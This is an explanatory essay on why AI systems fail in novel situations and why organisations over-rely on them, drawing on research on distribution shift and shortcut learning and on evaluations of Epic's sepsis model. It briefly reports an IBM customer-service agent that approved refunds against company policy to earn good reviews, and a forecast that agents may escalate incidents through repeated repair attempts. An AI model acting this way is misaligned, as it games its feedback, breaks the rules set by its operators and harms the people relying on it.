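# How reliable AI systems are in routine and novel situations, and why organisations over-rely on them

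## What reliability means in routine and in novel situations

The reliability of an AI system is how dependably it does what it should under stated conditions. It includes how often the system fails, how badly it fails, and whether it succeeds again when someone repeats the task. Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, which developers usually report as accuracy on a test. Many AI systems learn from data. They often do well in routine situations, where the data held many similar cases, and worse in novel ones, where it held few or none. An organisation that judges a system by its everyday record, or by the seller's figures, can therefore trust it too much.

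A drinks manufacturer used an AI system that could trigger production. When new holiday labels appeared, the system failed to recognise them, treated them as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production runs, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. John Bruggeman, chief information security officer at the technology-services company CBTS, described the case in a CNBC report of early 2026, which the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV relayed.

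This is a single anecdote about an unnamed company, with no error rate or description of the software, so it illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence of how common that mechanism is. Here, "novel" means outside what the system could recognise. The holiday labels were novel in this sense, even though they would surprise nobody who works in a drinks factory.

### Learning from examples, and testing on them

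A system that learns from data starts as a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Developers collect examples for which they know the right answer, such as photographs of cans, each paired with the product's name. The function produces an answer for each photograph, a formula measures how far off the answer is, and an algorithm adjusts the values to reduce the error. After many rounds, the answers are mostly right. The function has picked up whatever regularities helped to reduce the error, possibly including the colour of last summer's label, without anyone writing a rule for what a can looks like.

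A system can get its training examples right by memorising them, so developers hold some examples back and test on those. The system hasn't seen these examples, but they come from the same source as the ones it trained on. If a developer shuffles ten thousand photographs and sets two thousand aside for testing, both sets come from the same factory, the same cameras and the same months. A label missing from the training set is almost certainly missing from the test set too. The test therefore estimates the failure rate on further cases from that source, but not on cases from any other.

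*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on how to rank agents (language models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps), calls a random split of an existing benchmark the weakest test of a ranking: "passes are uninformative, failures are damning." This slightly understates the value of a pass when a system learned from the other part of the split, since the pass is then some evidence against plain memorising. The paper's criterion is predictive validity, the correlation between systems' rankings on the test and their rankings outside it.

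Fish counting shows the gap between the two kinds of test in practice. Fisheries on the Pacific coast of North America count salmon in sonar video, which experts mostly inspect by hand. In *CFC26*, Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues (2026) report that counting models that had done well on a 2022 benchmark did worse when they tried to deploy them. The drop was larger at sites that differed more from the river on which a model had trained. The 2022 benchmark had included rivers absent from training, but they were too similar to the training river to expose the problem, so even a test on new places can be too easy.

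The same team found two more ways a good score can mislead. When they re-annotated part of the old dataset, they recovered 55.1% more fish tracks, so the original labels had missed many fish. The old error measure also counted the size of each miscount but ignored its direction. Fisheries managers need the net number of fish heading upstream, so a model that steadily overcounts in one direction is much worse for them than one whose errors cancel out.

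### How the mix of cases shifts

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases a system was built on and the mix it meets in use. Statisticians describe that mix as a joint probability distribution over inputs X (a photograph, a patient's record) and outcomes Y (the product's name, the diagnosis). They can factor it in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of an outcome given the input, and P(X | Y) is the probability of an input given the outcome. In the usual kinds of shift, one factor changes while the factor it is multiplied by stays the same.

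Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but P(Y | X) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Contrast and brightness change, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same. Inputs differ similarly between rivers, with average density at the sites in *CFC26* ranging from 0.42 to 7.69 fish per frame.

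When the base rates P(Y) change but P(X | Y) does not, the change is called label shift or prior probability shift. This pattern fits problems in which the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infection that prevention makes rarer without changing the clinical signs in people who catch it. Such a shift can make a detector's alarms much less reliable, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a detector flags 90% of infected people and 5% of healthy ones. If 10% of people are infected, testing 1,000 people produces 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two alarms in three are right. If prevention cuts infections to 1%, the same test produces 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of alarms are right. Staff who learned to trust the alarms before infections fell would be badly wrong to keep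 trusting them.

In concept shift, also called concept drift, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) does not, so the same input now points to a different answer. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), this can arise where people define a category relative to some frame of reference. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns software that models what students know, calls it perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what the model tries to estimate. Concept shift is also hard to notice, because the incoming data look normal and the error shows up only once the true outcomes arrive.

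Real changes are seldom of only one kind, and some drops in performance involve little novelty. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides a loss of performance into three parts: more of the hard cases that training had covered often, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent in training. A company whose error rate rises may just be getting more of the difficult work it always had. In a practical test from Van Horn and colleagues, a model that does well on rivers it trained on but badly on unseen ones has failed to transfer. If it does badly on both, the likelier causes are too little training data, a poor signal or a river that is hard for any model.

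### Degrees of novelty

The kinds of shift describe what changed in the statistics. People who run a system usually know where and when they are using it, which is more concrete, so it is useful to distinguish four degrees of novelty on that basis.

- **A new site.** The task is the same and the place is different. Van Horn and colleagues test for this by leaving whole locations out of training and then counting fish there. Their dataset covers eleven locations on nine river systems, from Alaska to Northern California.
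- **A new period.** The place is the same and time has passed. A random split hides this, because it scatters examples from every month across both piles. The fish-counting team split each site's footage by date instead, so that a model trains on earlier clips and faces later ones. Newer methods are not always better at this. Levin and colleagues, whose work *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* cites, found that recent software for detecting students who game a tutoring program generalised worse to newer data than classic decision trees did.
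- **A rare case of a known kind.** The system has the right category but has seldom seen it in this form. Starbucks had an app that counted stockroom goods through an iPad's camera. In one store, as The Next Web's *Starbucks’ AI tool didn’t die in a pilot* recounts, the camera caught a reflection in a steel fridge and the app registered five cartons of oat milk as ten.
- **A new kind of problem.** The right answer is not among those the system can give. A classifier with two categories will put a member of a third into one of the two, unless its designers gave it a way to abstain.

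The last of these does not fit the statistical scheme well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the appearance of a new category as an example of label shift, while *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* limits prior probability shift to settings that share the same categories. The second usage is clearer because an engineer can often correct for the new base rate when a category becomes rarer, but reweighting cannot add a category the system lacks.

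The four are also not strictly ordered by danger, since a new river much like the old one may cause no trouble. The holiday cans could fit more than one of the four. They were a new period for the factory, and they may also have been a new kind of problem for the software if it had no category for a valid label it had not seen before.

### What "self-learning" can mean

Sellers and journalists often call these systems self-learning, which suggests that they adapt to novel cases on their own. Whether they do depends on which of three arrangements the term refers to.

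In one arrangement, developers train the system and then freeze it, so it does not learn from the holiday cans, however many it processes.

In another, developers periodically retrain the system and release a new version. The Starbucks app needed retraining to handle seasonal cups and limited-time packaging. According to GeekWire's account of a Fast Company investigation, retraining could take up to six weeks, and the developers at NomadGo, the startup that built the app, sometimes heard of a new item only once it was on the shelves. Six weeks is a large part of a holiday season, so an update can arrive when the novel situation is nearly over.

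A system can also keep learning while in use, by adjusting to what happens after each decision. The feedback it adapts to may not reflect what its owner cares about. Știrile ProTV reports that IBM found a customer-service agent that had begun approving refunds against company policy. These approvals had brought it positive reviews, and it had started optimising for reviews. The outlet gives no technical detail, so it is unclear whether the underlying model changed or the agent only kept notes from earlier conversations.

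### A small share of cases, a large share of failures

The everyday record and the failures in novel cases fit into one formula. Let q be the share of novel cases among all the cases a system meets. Then:

overall failure rate = (1 − q) × routine failure rate + q × novel failure rate

In a hypothetical example, a system fails on 1% of routine cases and 30% of novel ones, and q, the share of cases that are novel, is 2%. Of 10,000 cases, 9,800 are routine and produce 98 failures, while 200 are novel and produce 60. The overall failure rate is 1.58%, and novel cases account for 38% of the failures. If q rises to 10%, perhaps because the company opens in a new region, the overall rate rises to 3.9% even though the system has not changed.

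| Share of novel cases (q) | Routine failures per 10,000 cases | Novel failures per 10,000 cases | Overall failure rate | Share of failures that are novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 1.00% | 0% |
| 2% | 98 | 60 | 1.58% | 38% |
| 10% | 90 | 300 | 3.90% | 77% |

The top row is roughly the result that a held-out test from the original source would give. At these failure rates, novel cases cause more than half of all failures once q exceeds about 3.2%.

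The formula resembles, in simpler form, a decomposition that Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) use in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* to diagnose a decline in performance. They first ask how much worse a system would do if only the inputs changed, and then how much a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes adds. The rise from 1.58% to 3.9% comes entirely from the change in inputs. If the relation also changed, raising the failure rate in novel situations from 30% to 40%, the overall rate would rise by another percentage point to 4.9%.

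Singh and colleagues also warn that average accuracy can hide a large drop for some patients. They imagine a model for predicting hospital readmissions that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but it could come from a twenty-point drop for a tenth of the patients and no change for the rest.

The formula sorts cases into two bins, but the fish counts suggest a gradient, with larger drops at sites further from the training conditions. It also leaves out timing, and novel cases tend to come in bunches. Two per cent of a year's cases is about one week's worth, so if all the novel cases arrive in the same week, the system fails on 30% of its work that week. A drinks maker that switches a whole line to holiday labels is in roughly that position. For the rest of the year, the company would see a failure rate of 1% and learn almost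 nothing about the system's failure rate on novel cases.

### Belief and behaviour

A manager who believes the 1% figure when the system now fails 3.9% of the time is overestimating its reliability. That is a mistaken belief, whereas over-reliance is a behaviour. It means acting on a system's output more often, or with less checking, than its reliability warrants. Mitchell Amador, chief executive of the security company Immunefi, is talking about belief when he complains in the same CNBC report that people have too much confidence in these systems.

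Overestimating an AI system and over-relying on it often go together, but either can occur alone. A manager who overestimates the system may still have every order checked because an auditor insists on it. The reverse happened at a Starbucks store in Graham, Texas. According to The Next Web, patchy Wi-Fi wiped the store manager's count partway through, and her superiors had already ruled out counting by hand, so the store had no usable number. She could see that the app had failed, so a more accurate belief would not have helped. The over-reliance lay in the rule against counting by hand, which left her without a fallback.

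Under-reliance is also an error. The Starbucks app was meant to cut an hour of counting to 10 to 12 minutes, and a store that then recounted every shelf by hand would have paid for the tool and lost the time savings. The right amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure would do, and a miscounted carton does less harm than a wrong dose of medicine. When a system fails on 1% of routine cases and 30% of novel ones, checking every case equally will probably be wasteful on the routine ones, too light on the novel ones, or both. Heavy checking is not always under-reliance, though, and fisheries staff have good reason to keep reviewing sonar footage by hand as long as the models perform poorly on rivers they were not trained on.

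## Three views of why organisations misjudge AI reliability

People who study AI systems, and people who run them, explain why organisations misjudge them in three broad ways, which point to different remedies.

The brittleness view holds that learned systems fail in unfamiliar conditions, and that a good record in everyday use hides how badly. The progress view holds that reliability rises with capability and experience, so the weakness in novel cases is temporary, and organisations often lose more by refusing a good system than by trusting it. The organisational view holds that the main error lies in how organisations buy, trust and check AI systems, and that a better system can make that error worse. These labels are a convenience, since most of the writers discussed below would accept something from each view, and some concede points that support a rival one.

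### The brittleness view

A learning algorithm picks up any pattern that reduces the error on its training examples, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. If most photographs of cows show them on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach.

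In a medical case they cite, a model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of scans at hospital A and 5% at hospital B show pneumonia. If each hospital supplies half the scans, a model that answers "pneumonia" for every scan from A and "healthy" for every scan from B is right 87.5% of the time without using any information about the lungs. This rule is no help with scans from hospital C, which has a different token.

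Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy version, training a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the images by at least three rules, using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images indicated that shape was the intended rule, and all three rules would also work on held-out images with the same layout. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer.

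Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data, the obvious remedy, is enough, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities. Cows do mostly stand on grass, so another million farm photographs will mostly contain more grass. They add that these networks often generalise very widely, but in ways nobody intended. For instance, a standard network will label an abstract pattern as a guitar with high certainty. This is a problem for organisations, because a system that answers novel cases confidently gives staff no signal that the cases are novel.

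Sometimes the data make a shortcut unavoidable. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on ink markings around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink carried real information, and a model would have to use it to get the best possible score on that data. Two models trained the same way would share the defect. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and argue that it is only part of the problem.

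Their own subject is underspecification, which arises when several solutions fit the data equally well. Suppose we know from the data only that x + y = 10. Then x = 5, y = 5 fits perfectly, and so does x = 2, y = 8. Both pass any test of the sum, but they give different answers on a later task that depends on x alone. A large network has a vast number of adjustable values, often more than it has training examples, so many different settings fit the data about equally well. Developers who choose a model only by its accuracy on held-out data get an arbitrary one of these settings. The result can depend on something as trivial as the random seed, a number that fixes chance elements of training such as the network's starting values.

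On this view, underspecified models with the same test score should perform differently from one another when conditions change, whereas a structural failure should affect all models trained on the same data alike. D'Amour and colleagues report such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Two products with the same score are therefore not interchangeable for a buyer, and a successful trial of last year's version is weak evidence about a version the vendor has since retrained. However, a model that behaves well in new conditions may be among the high scorers, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that steering training towards it need not reduce accuracy on routine cases.

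These papers date from 2020 and deal mainly with models that classify or predict. A newer version of the argument concerns agents and doesn't depend on shortcuts. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, start from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where engineers treat reliability as several properties. They ask whether a system repeats its results, copes with altered conditions and can detect when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. They call all of these "independent of raw capability".

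Two AI agents might each complete 60% of a company's tasks. If agent A always succeeds on the same 60%, the company can hand over those tasks and keep the rest. But if agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task, the company can't safely hand over any of them. The Princeton group reports that recent gains in capability have brought only small gains in reliability. On this view, new models with higher scores are likely to keep surprising the companies that deploy them.

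### The progress view

Geirhos and colleagues give the progress view some support when they note that robots trained in simulation cope much better with the real world if developers vary the simulation's colours, sizes, textures and lighting. Similarly, training a cow detector on photographs of cows on beaches, in barns and on roads might stop it relying on grass, though a million more farm photographs may not.

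More generally, broad training should turn novel cases into routine ones. The next hospital will probably be less unfamiliar to a system trained on data from a hundred hospitals than to one trained on data from three. As the share of novel cases falls, so does the overall failure rate, even if the system still fails on 30% of the cases that remain novel. The disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is therefore a narrow one about whether larger collections of data are also more varied in the respects that matter.

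Scaling laws give some support to the expectation that models will keep improving. They describe how a model's error falls in a regular pattern as developers increase its size, training data and computation. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) summarises this research and points out that it typically measures a model working alone on a benchmark. Falling benchmark errors are only weak evidence about how a model will handle a factory's new label or a hospital's new scanner, because even a very large training set may not include them.

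This line of thought makes reliability redundant as a separate concern if taken far enough. A system that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection for a perfect system, just as a classifier that makes no errors is automatically fair to every group. But they call it "practically vacuous", because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways, and a model that scores highly on a benchmark can do much worse when the inputs vary slightly.

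This reply works better for consistency than for harm. If a system succeeds in a share *a* of its attempts, averaged over tasks, then the chance that one of two independent attempts at the same task succeeds and the other fails is at most 2*a*(1 − *a*). This limit is 48% at 60% accuracy, 18% at 90% and about 2% at 99%, so a system that becomes accurate enough must also become consistent. Accuracy sets no similar limit on harm, because a system that fails only once in a thousand attempts may delete a customer database when it does.

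The point about ever harder benchmarks also matters less to a company than to a researcher, because a firm that processes invoices doesn't need a system that can pass next year's benchmark. On that fixed task, a system might get close to the limit at which Rabanser and colleagues concede the argument, and unusual invoices would then cause many of the remaining errors.

Holders of the progress view also argue that, because people fail in novel situations too, a system should be judged by whether it fails more often than the people it would replace. This argument is well developed for driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes work by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who found that introducing such cars when they are just better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over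 30 years. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, who then ran the US road-safety agency, pointed to the 35,200 deaths on American roads the year before. If cars that were 10% safer had done all of that year's driving, about 3,500 fewer people would have died.

Kalra and Groves's figure comes from a model of future deaths, so it depends on the model's assumptions. They also assume that the cars are known to be better than human drivers, which people who hold the brittleness view will doubt if most of the testing took place on familiar roads. If the average is sound, however, the death toll is the same even if the remaining crashes are of strange kinds.

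Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has made the same comparison for hallucination, the confident statement of something false. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reported his suspicion that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". Amodei has a commercial interest in the claim that models hallucinate less, but his claim that their errors are more surprising supports the brittleness view. Experienced checkers know roughly which mistakes people make and where to look for them, so a check designed for human errors may miss a surprising one.

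If a system is better than the people it would replace, refusing to use it leads to worse results, and people do sometimes refuse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave that name to the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical formula. Comparisons of the two go back to 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found that formulas did better than human judges. A later analysis of 136 studies, which Dietvorst and colleagues cite, found that algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average.

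Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the aversion to people judging an algorithm's errors more harshly than a human's. A driver may stop using a GPS after it suggests a bad detour, yet think little of choosing one themselves. In one of their experiments, participants forecast how well past MBA students had done. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts, with the true result after each, and others didn't. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus for accuracy would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. Across five such studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Someone who holds the progress view would therefore expect organisations to abandon good systems too early and lose money as a result.

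This evidence has two limits. First, the model forecast results for the same kind of student it was built on, so the cases were routine and its better record was a good reason to choose it. A good record is a much weaker reason in a novel situation. Second, the experiments concern what happens after people see an algorithm err. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and notes that others have cited the earlier paper as if it showed how often people use algorithms in general. The two findings are consistent if trust starts high and drops after a visible error. An organisation could then trust a system that errs mostly in novel situations through months of routine work, and lose too much of that trust after a single week of visible errors.

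### The organisational view

The classic statement of the organisational view is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge describes designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining work tends to be rare and difficult, and operators no longer get practice from doing the easy work.

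Bainbridge argues that operators lose skill when they only monitor a process. A skilled operator can move a process to a new setting with very few actions, but after a long period of only watching, the same person may overshoot, correct and overshoot again, and find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or their own handling is poor. Their knowledge of the process also fades, because people build and keep it by using it and seeing the results. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called in by an alarm has no such preparation. When a person has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

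Watching is not easy either. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. She says operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also calls the job "an impossible task" because the company installed the automatic system to make better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right.

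Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for those has to teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. A company that automated to save on labour is unlikely to want to pay for that training.

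*AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to agents that do white-collar work while a human operator monitors them. Her point about time pressure applies less well here. Her operators often had minutes or seconds to act, and she thought people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Somebody checking a draft contract can take an afternoon. But the loss of practice and the tedium of monitoring remain, because they don't depend on a deadline.

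Software companies keep engineers on call at all hours because some failures need fast repair. Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, proposes that AI agents should respond first and call a person only when they meet something novel. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, worries that the agents may instead attempt a repair, make things worse and keep trying, so that the engineers arrive late to a problem that was too hard for the agents and has since grown. Tane's proposal depends on the agents recognising novel cases, which a system that answers confidently by a shortcut fails to do. Hochstein is making a forecast and doesn't estimate how often this would happen. He also expects the agents to succeed in many cases, which would encourage a team to keep the arrangement.

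Even a long record may not include any failures on novel cases. If a team has watched a system handle 10,000 orders, only five of them novel, and the system fails on 30% of novel cases, there is about a one-in-six chance that the team has seen no such failure.

Misplaced confidence also changes how people work. In a mathematical model by Qi and Wang, a worker divides limited time among projects done jointly with an AI system. Putting less effort into each project lets the worker take on more of them but lowers each one's chance of success. Every improvement in the system benefits a worker who judges it correctly, but one who overestimates it puts too little effort into each project, so over some range a better system can lead to a worse overall result.

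Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker has 40 hours and spends one hour on each project. With the old system, 90% of the 40 projects succeed, making 36 successes. With a new system and the same effort, 92% would succeed, making almost 37. But the new system impresses the worker so much that they spend only half an hour on each project. They finish 80 projects, of which only 40% succeed, making 32. In Qi and Wang's model, a better system can lead to fewer successes in this way, but only when the lost effort outweighs the technical gain. Underestimating the system only slows the gains from improving it. The model doesn't show that improvements often reduce the number of successes.

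Organisations may misjudge an AI system's reliability before anyone uses it, because buyers often can't observe reliability until they have paid. Economists usually illustrate this problem with used cars. Only the seller knows whether a car is sound, so the buyer offers a price that suits an average car. Owners of sound cars then decline to sell, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale.

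Suppose vendors A and B both sell systems that fail on 1% of routine cases. Vendor A has paid for testing and training at many extra sites, so its system fails on 10% of novel cases, while vendor B's fails on 30%. Both can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy on a test drawn from familiar data. If 10% of a buyer's cases are novel, the overall failure rate would be 1.9% with A and 3.9% with B. But the advertised accuracy is the same, so the buyer has no reason to pay A more, and A can't recover the cost of its extra work. A trial may not reveal the difference, because in 500 cases of which ten are novel, the buyer should expect about six failures from A's system and eight from B's, a gap that chance alone often produces.

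The used-car argument assumes that the seller knows the quality of the goods, but the vendor of an underspecified model may not know how reliable it is. The vendor's ignorance hardly helps the buyer, since a vendor who can't charge more for reliability has little reason to measure it. The argument applies less to buyers who can insist on independent tests or on paying by results.

### Where the views part

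None of these arguments can establish how much worse systems do on novel cases. If 10% of a company's cases are novel and its system fails on 1% of routine cases, a 3% failure rate on novel cases gives an overall rate of 1.2%, and the novel cases are a minor problem. If the system fails on 30% of novel cases, they cause most of the failures. Only measurement can show which rate is closer to the truth for a given kind of system. Assessing the progress view also requires measuring how often experienced people get the same cases wrong.

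Average accuracy can rise without this penalty shrinking, because a system can get better at routine cases and stay just as bad at novel ones. Finding out whether the penalty is shrinking would require testing both older and newer systems on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Learning after deployment might also shrink it, provided somebody supplies the right answers while the novel situation lasts. Hochstein expects more advanced agents to behave in more complex ways without becoming more like people, which would make them harder for their colleagues to predict.

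The views also differ on whether people overestimate or underestimate a system. If same-source tests hide shortcuts, even a careful manager who reads the test results will overestimate it. Algorithm aversion leads people to underestimate it, at least once they have watched it fail. Qi and Wang summarise a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, because of how they verify its output and because they explore too little. For example, a clinic that dismisses an alarm and orders no further test may never learn that the alarm was right. Tests at new sites would help the careful manager, and a record of human errors might persuade somebody who distrusts the system. Neither would help the clinic much until it followed up some of the alarms it dismissed.

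People who might otherwise agree differ over how far to rely on human checking. Rabanser and colleagues regard human review of an agent's output as a backstop, and credit it with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. Bainbridge's argument gives reasons to expect that backstop to weaken as the system improves. Bastani and Cachon, whose work Qi and Wang also review, find that stronger AI can make it harder to reward checkers for vigilance. This is plausible, since a manager will struggle to tell an attentive checker from an inattentive one when there are almost no errors to catch. The quality of checking greatly affects how many failures remain. If a system fails on 30% of novel cases, 3% of novel cases still go wrong when checkers catch nine failures in ten, compared with 24% when they catch two in ten.

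## Hospital prediction systems in new hospitals and new periods

Hospitals are good places to test how a learned system performs in unfamiliar conditions, because many of them use the same product and their records later show which patients fell ill. The Epic Sepsis Model has had the most outside testing of these products. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before independent researchers had properly evaluated it.

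Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that gives every patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff see an alert when the score reaches a threshold, which each hospital can choose.

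Researchers use two main measures to judge such a model. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so a model can have a high AUC and still raise mostly false alarms.

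### The first version

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients, and about 12% of those alerts were right. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis and missed the other 67%. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in good time, and these were the patients for whom a warning could have mattered most.

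The comparison between Epic's results and the Michigan team's can't separate the effect of a new hospital from the effect of a different definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the definitions in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, though he thought its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

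The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors who order antibiotics already suspect an infection, so the order helps predict sepsis but is useless as a warning. The order resembles the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions in the skin-cancer photographs. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) reports that the model couldn't tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

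Comparing hospitals gives better evidence that a model's performance depends on where it is used if researchers apply the same test at each one. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study that did this for Epic's sepsis model, using more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to detect in patients whose other illnesses cause many of the same signs.

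### When COVID-19 changed the patients

A hospital's patients can also change over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients triggering an alert from the first version on a given day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

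Part of this rise came from a drop in the number of patients, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and lost many patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert. If alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts.

The patients who remained were sicker on average, so many of the additional alerts may have been right. Wong and Cao's team counted alerts but did not measure their accuracy, so the increase in workload does not show that the system became less reliable. Staff still had to deal with 43% more alerts during an emergency. Many hospitals had also designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit a patient with a virus.

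### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 emergency department visits and hospital stays in four US health systems, starting as soon as each had switched to it.

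The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which is consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found at three sites. The first version, still running in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The second version did better at every site and on every measure. It also depended less on what doctors already knew, since its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers moved the cutoff to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Improvement of this kind is what we would expect under the progress view.

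Learned models can also keep their accuracy across settings better than the simple scoring rules they replace. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, in one hospital, the fixed rules lost accuracy in departments where the measurements they relied on were less informative, while the learned models' accuracy was more stable.

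The four health systems still got quite different results from Epic's second version. To compare them, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
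| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alarm | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

MetroHealth had the highest AUC and the fewest false alarms per healthy patient, but its alarms were correct less often than Oregon's because it had a lower base rate, the share of patients who have sepsis. Of 1,000 encounters in Oregon, 64 involve sepsis. The model catches about 38 of them and raises false alarms for 12% of the other 936, or about 112, so roughly a quarter of its alarms are correct. Of 1,000 encounters at MetroHealth, only 18 involve sepsis. The model catches about 11 of them and raises about 39 false alarms, so only about a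 fifth of its alarms are correct. If MetroHealth had Oregon's base rate but kept its own error rates, half of its alarms would be correct.

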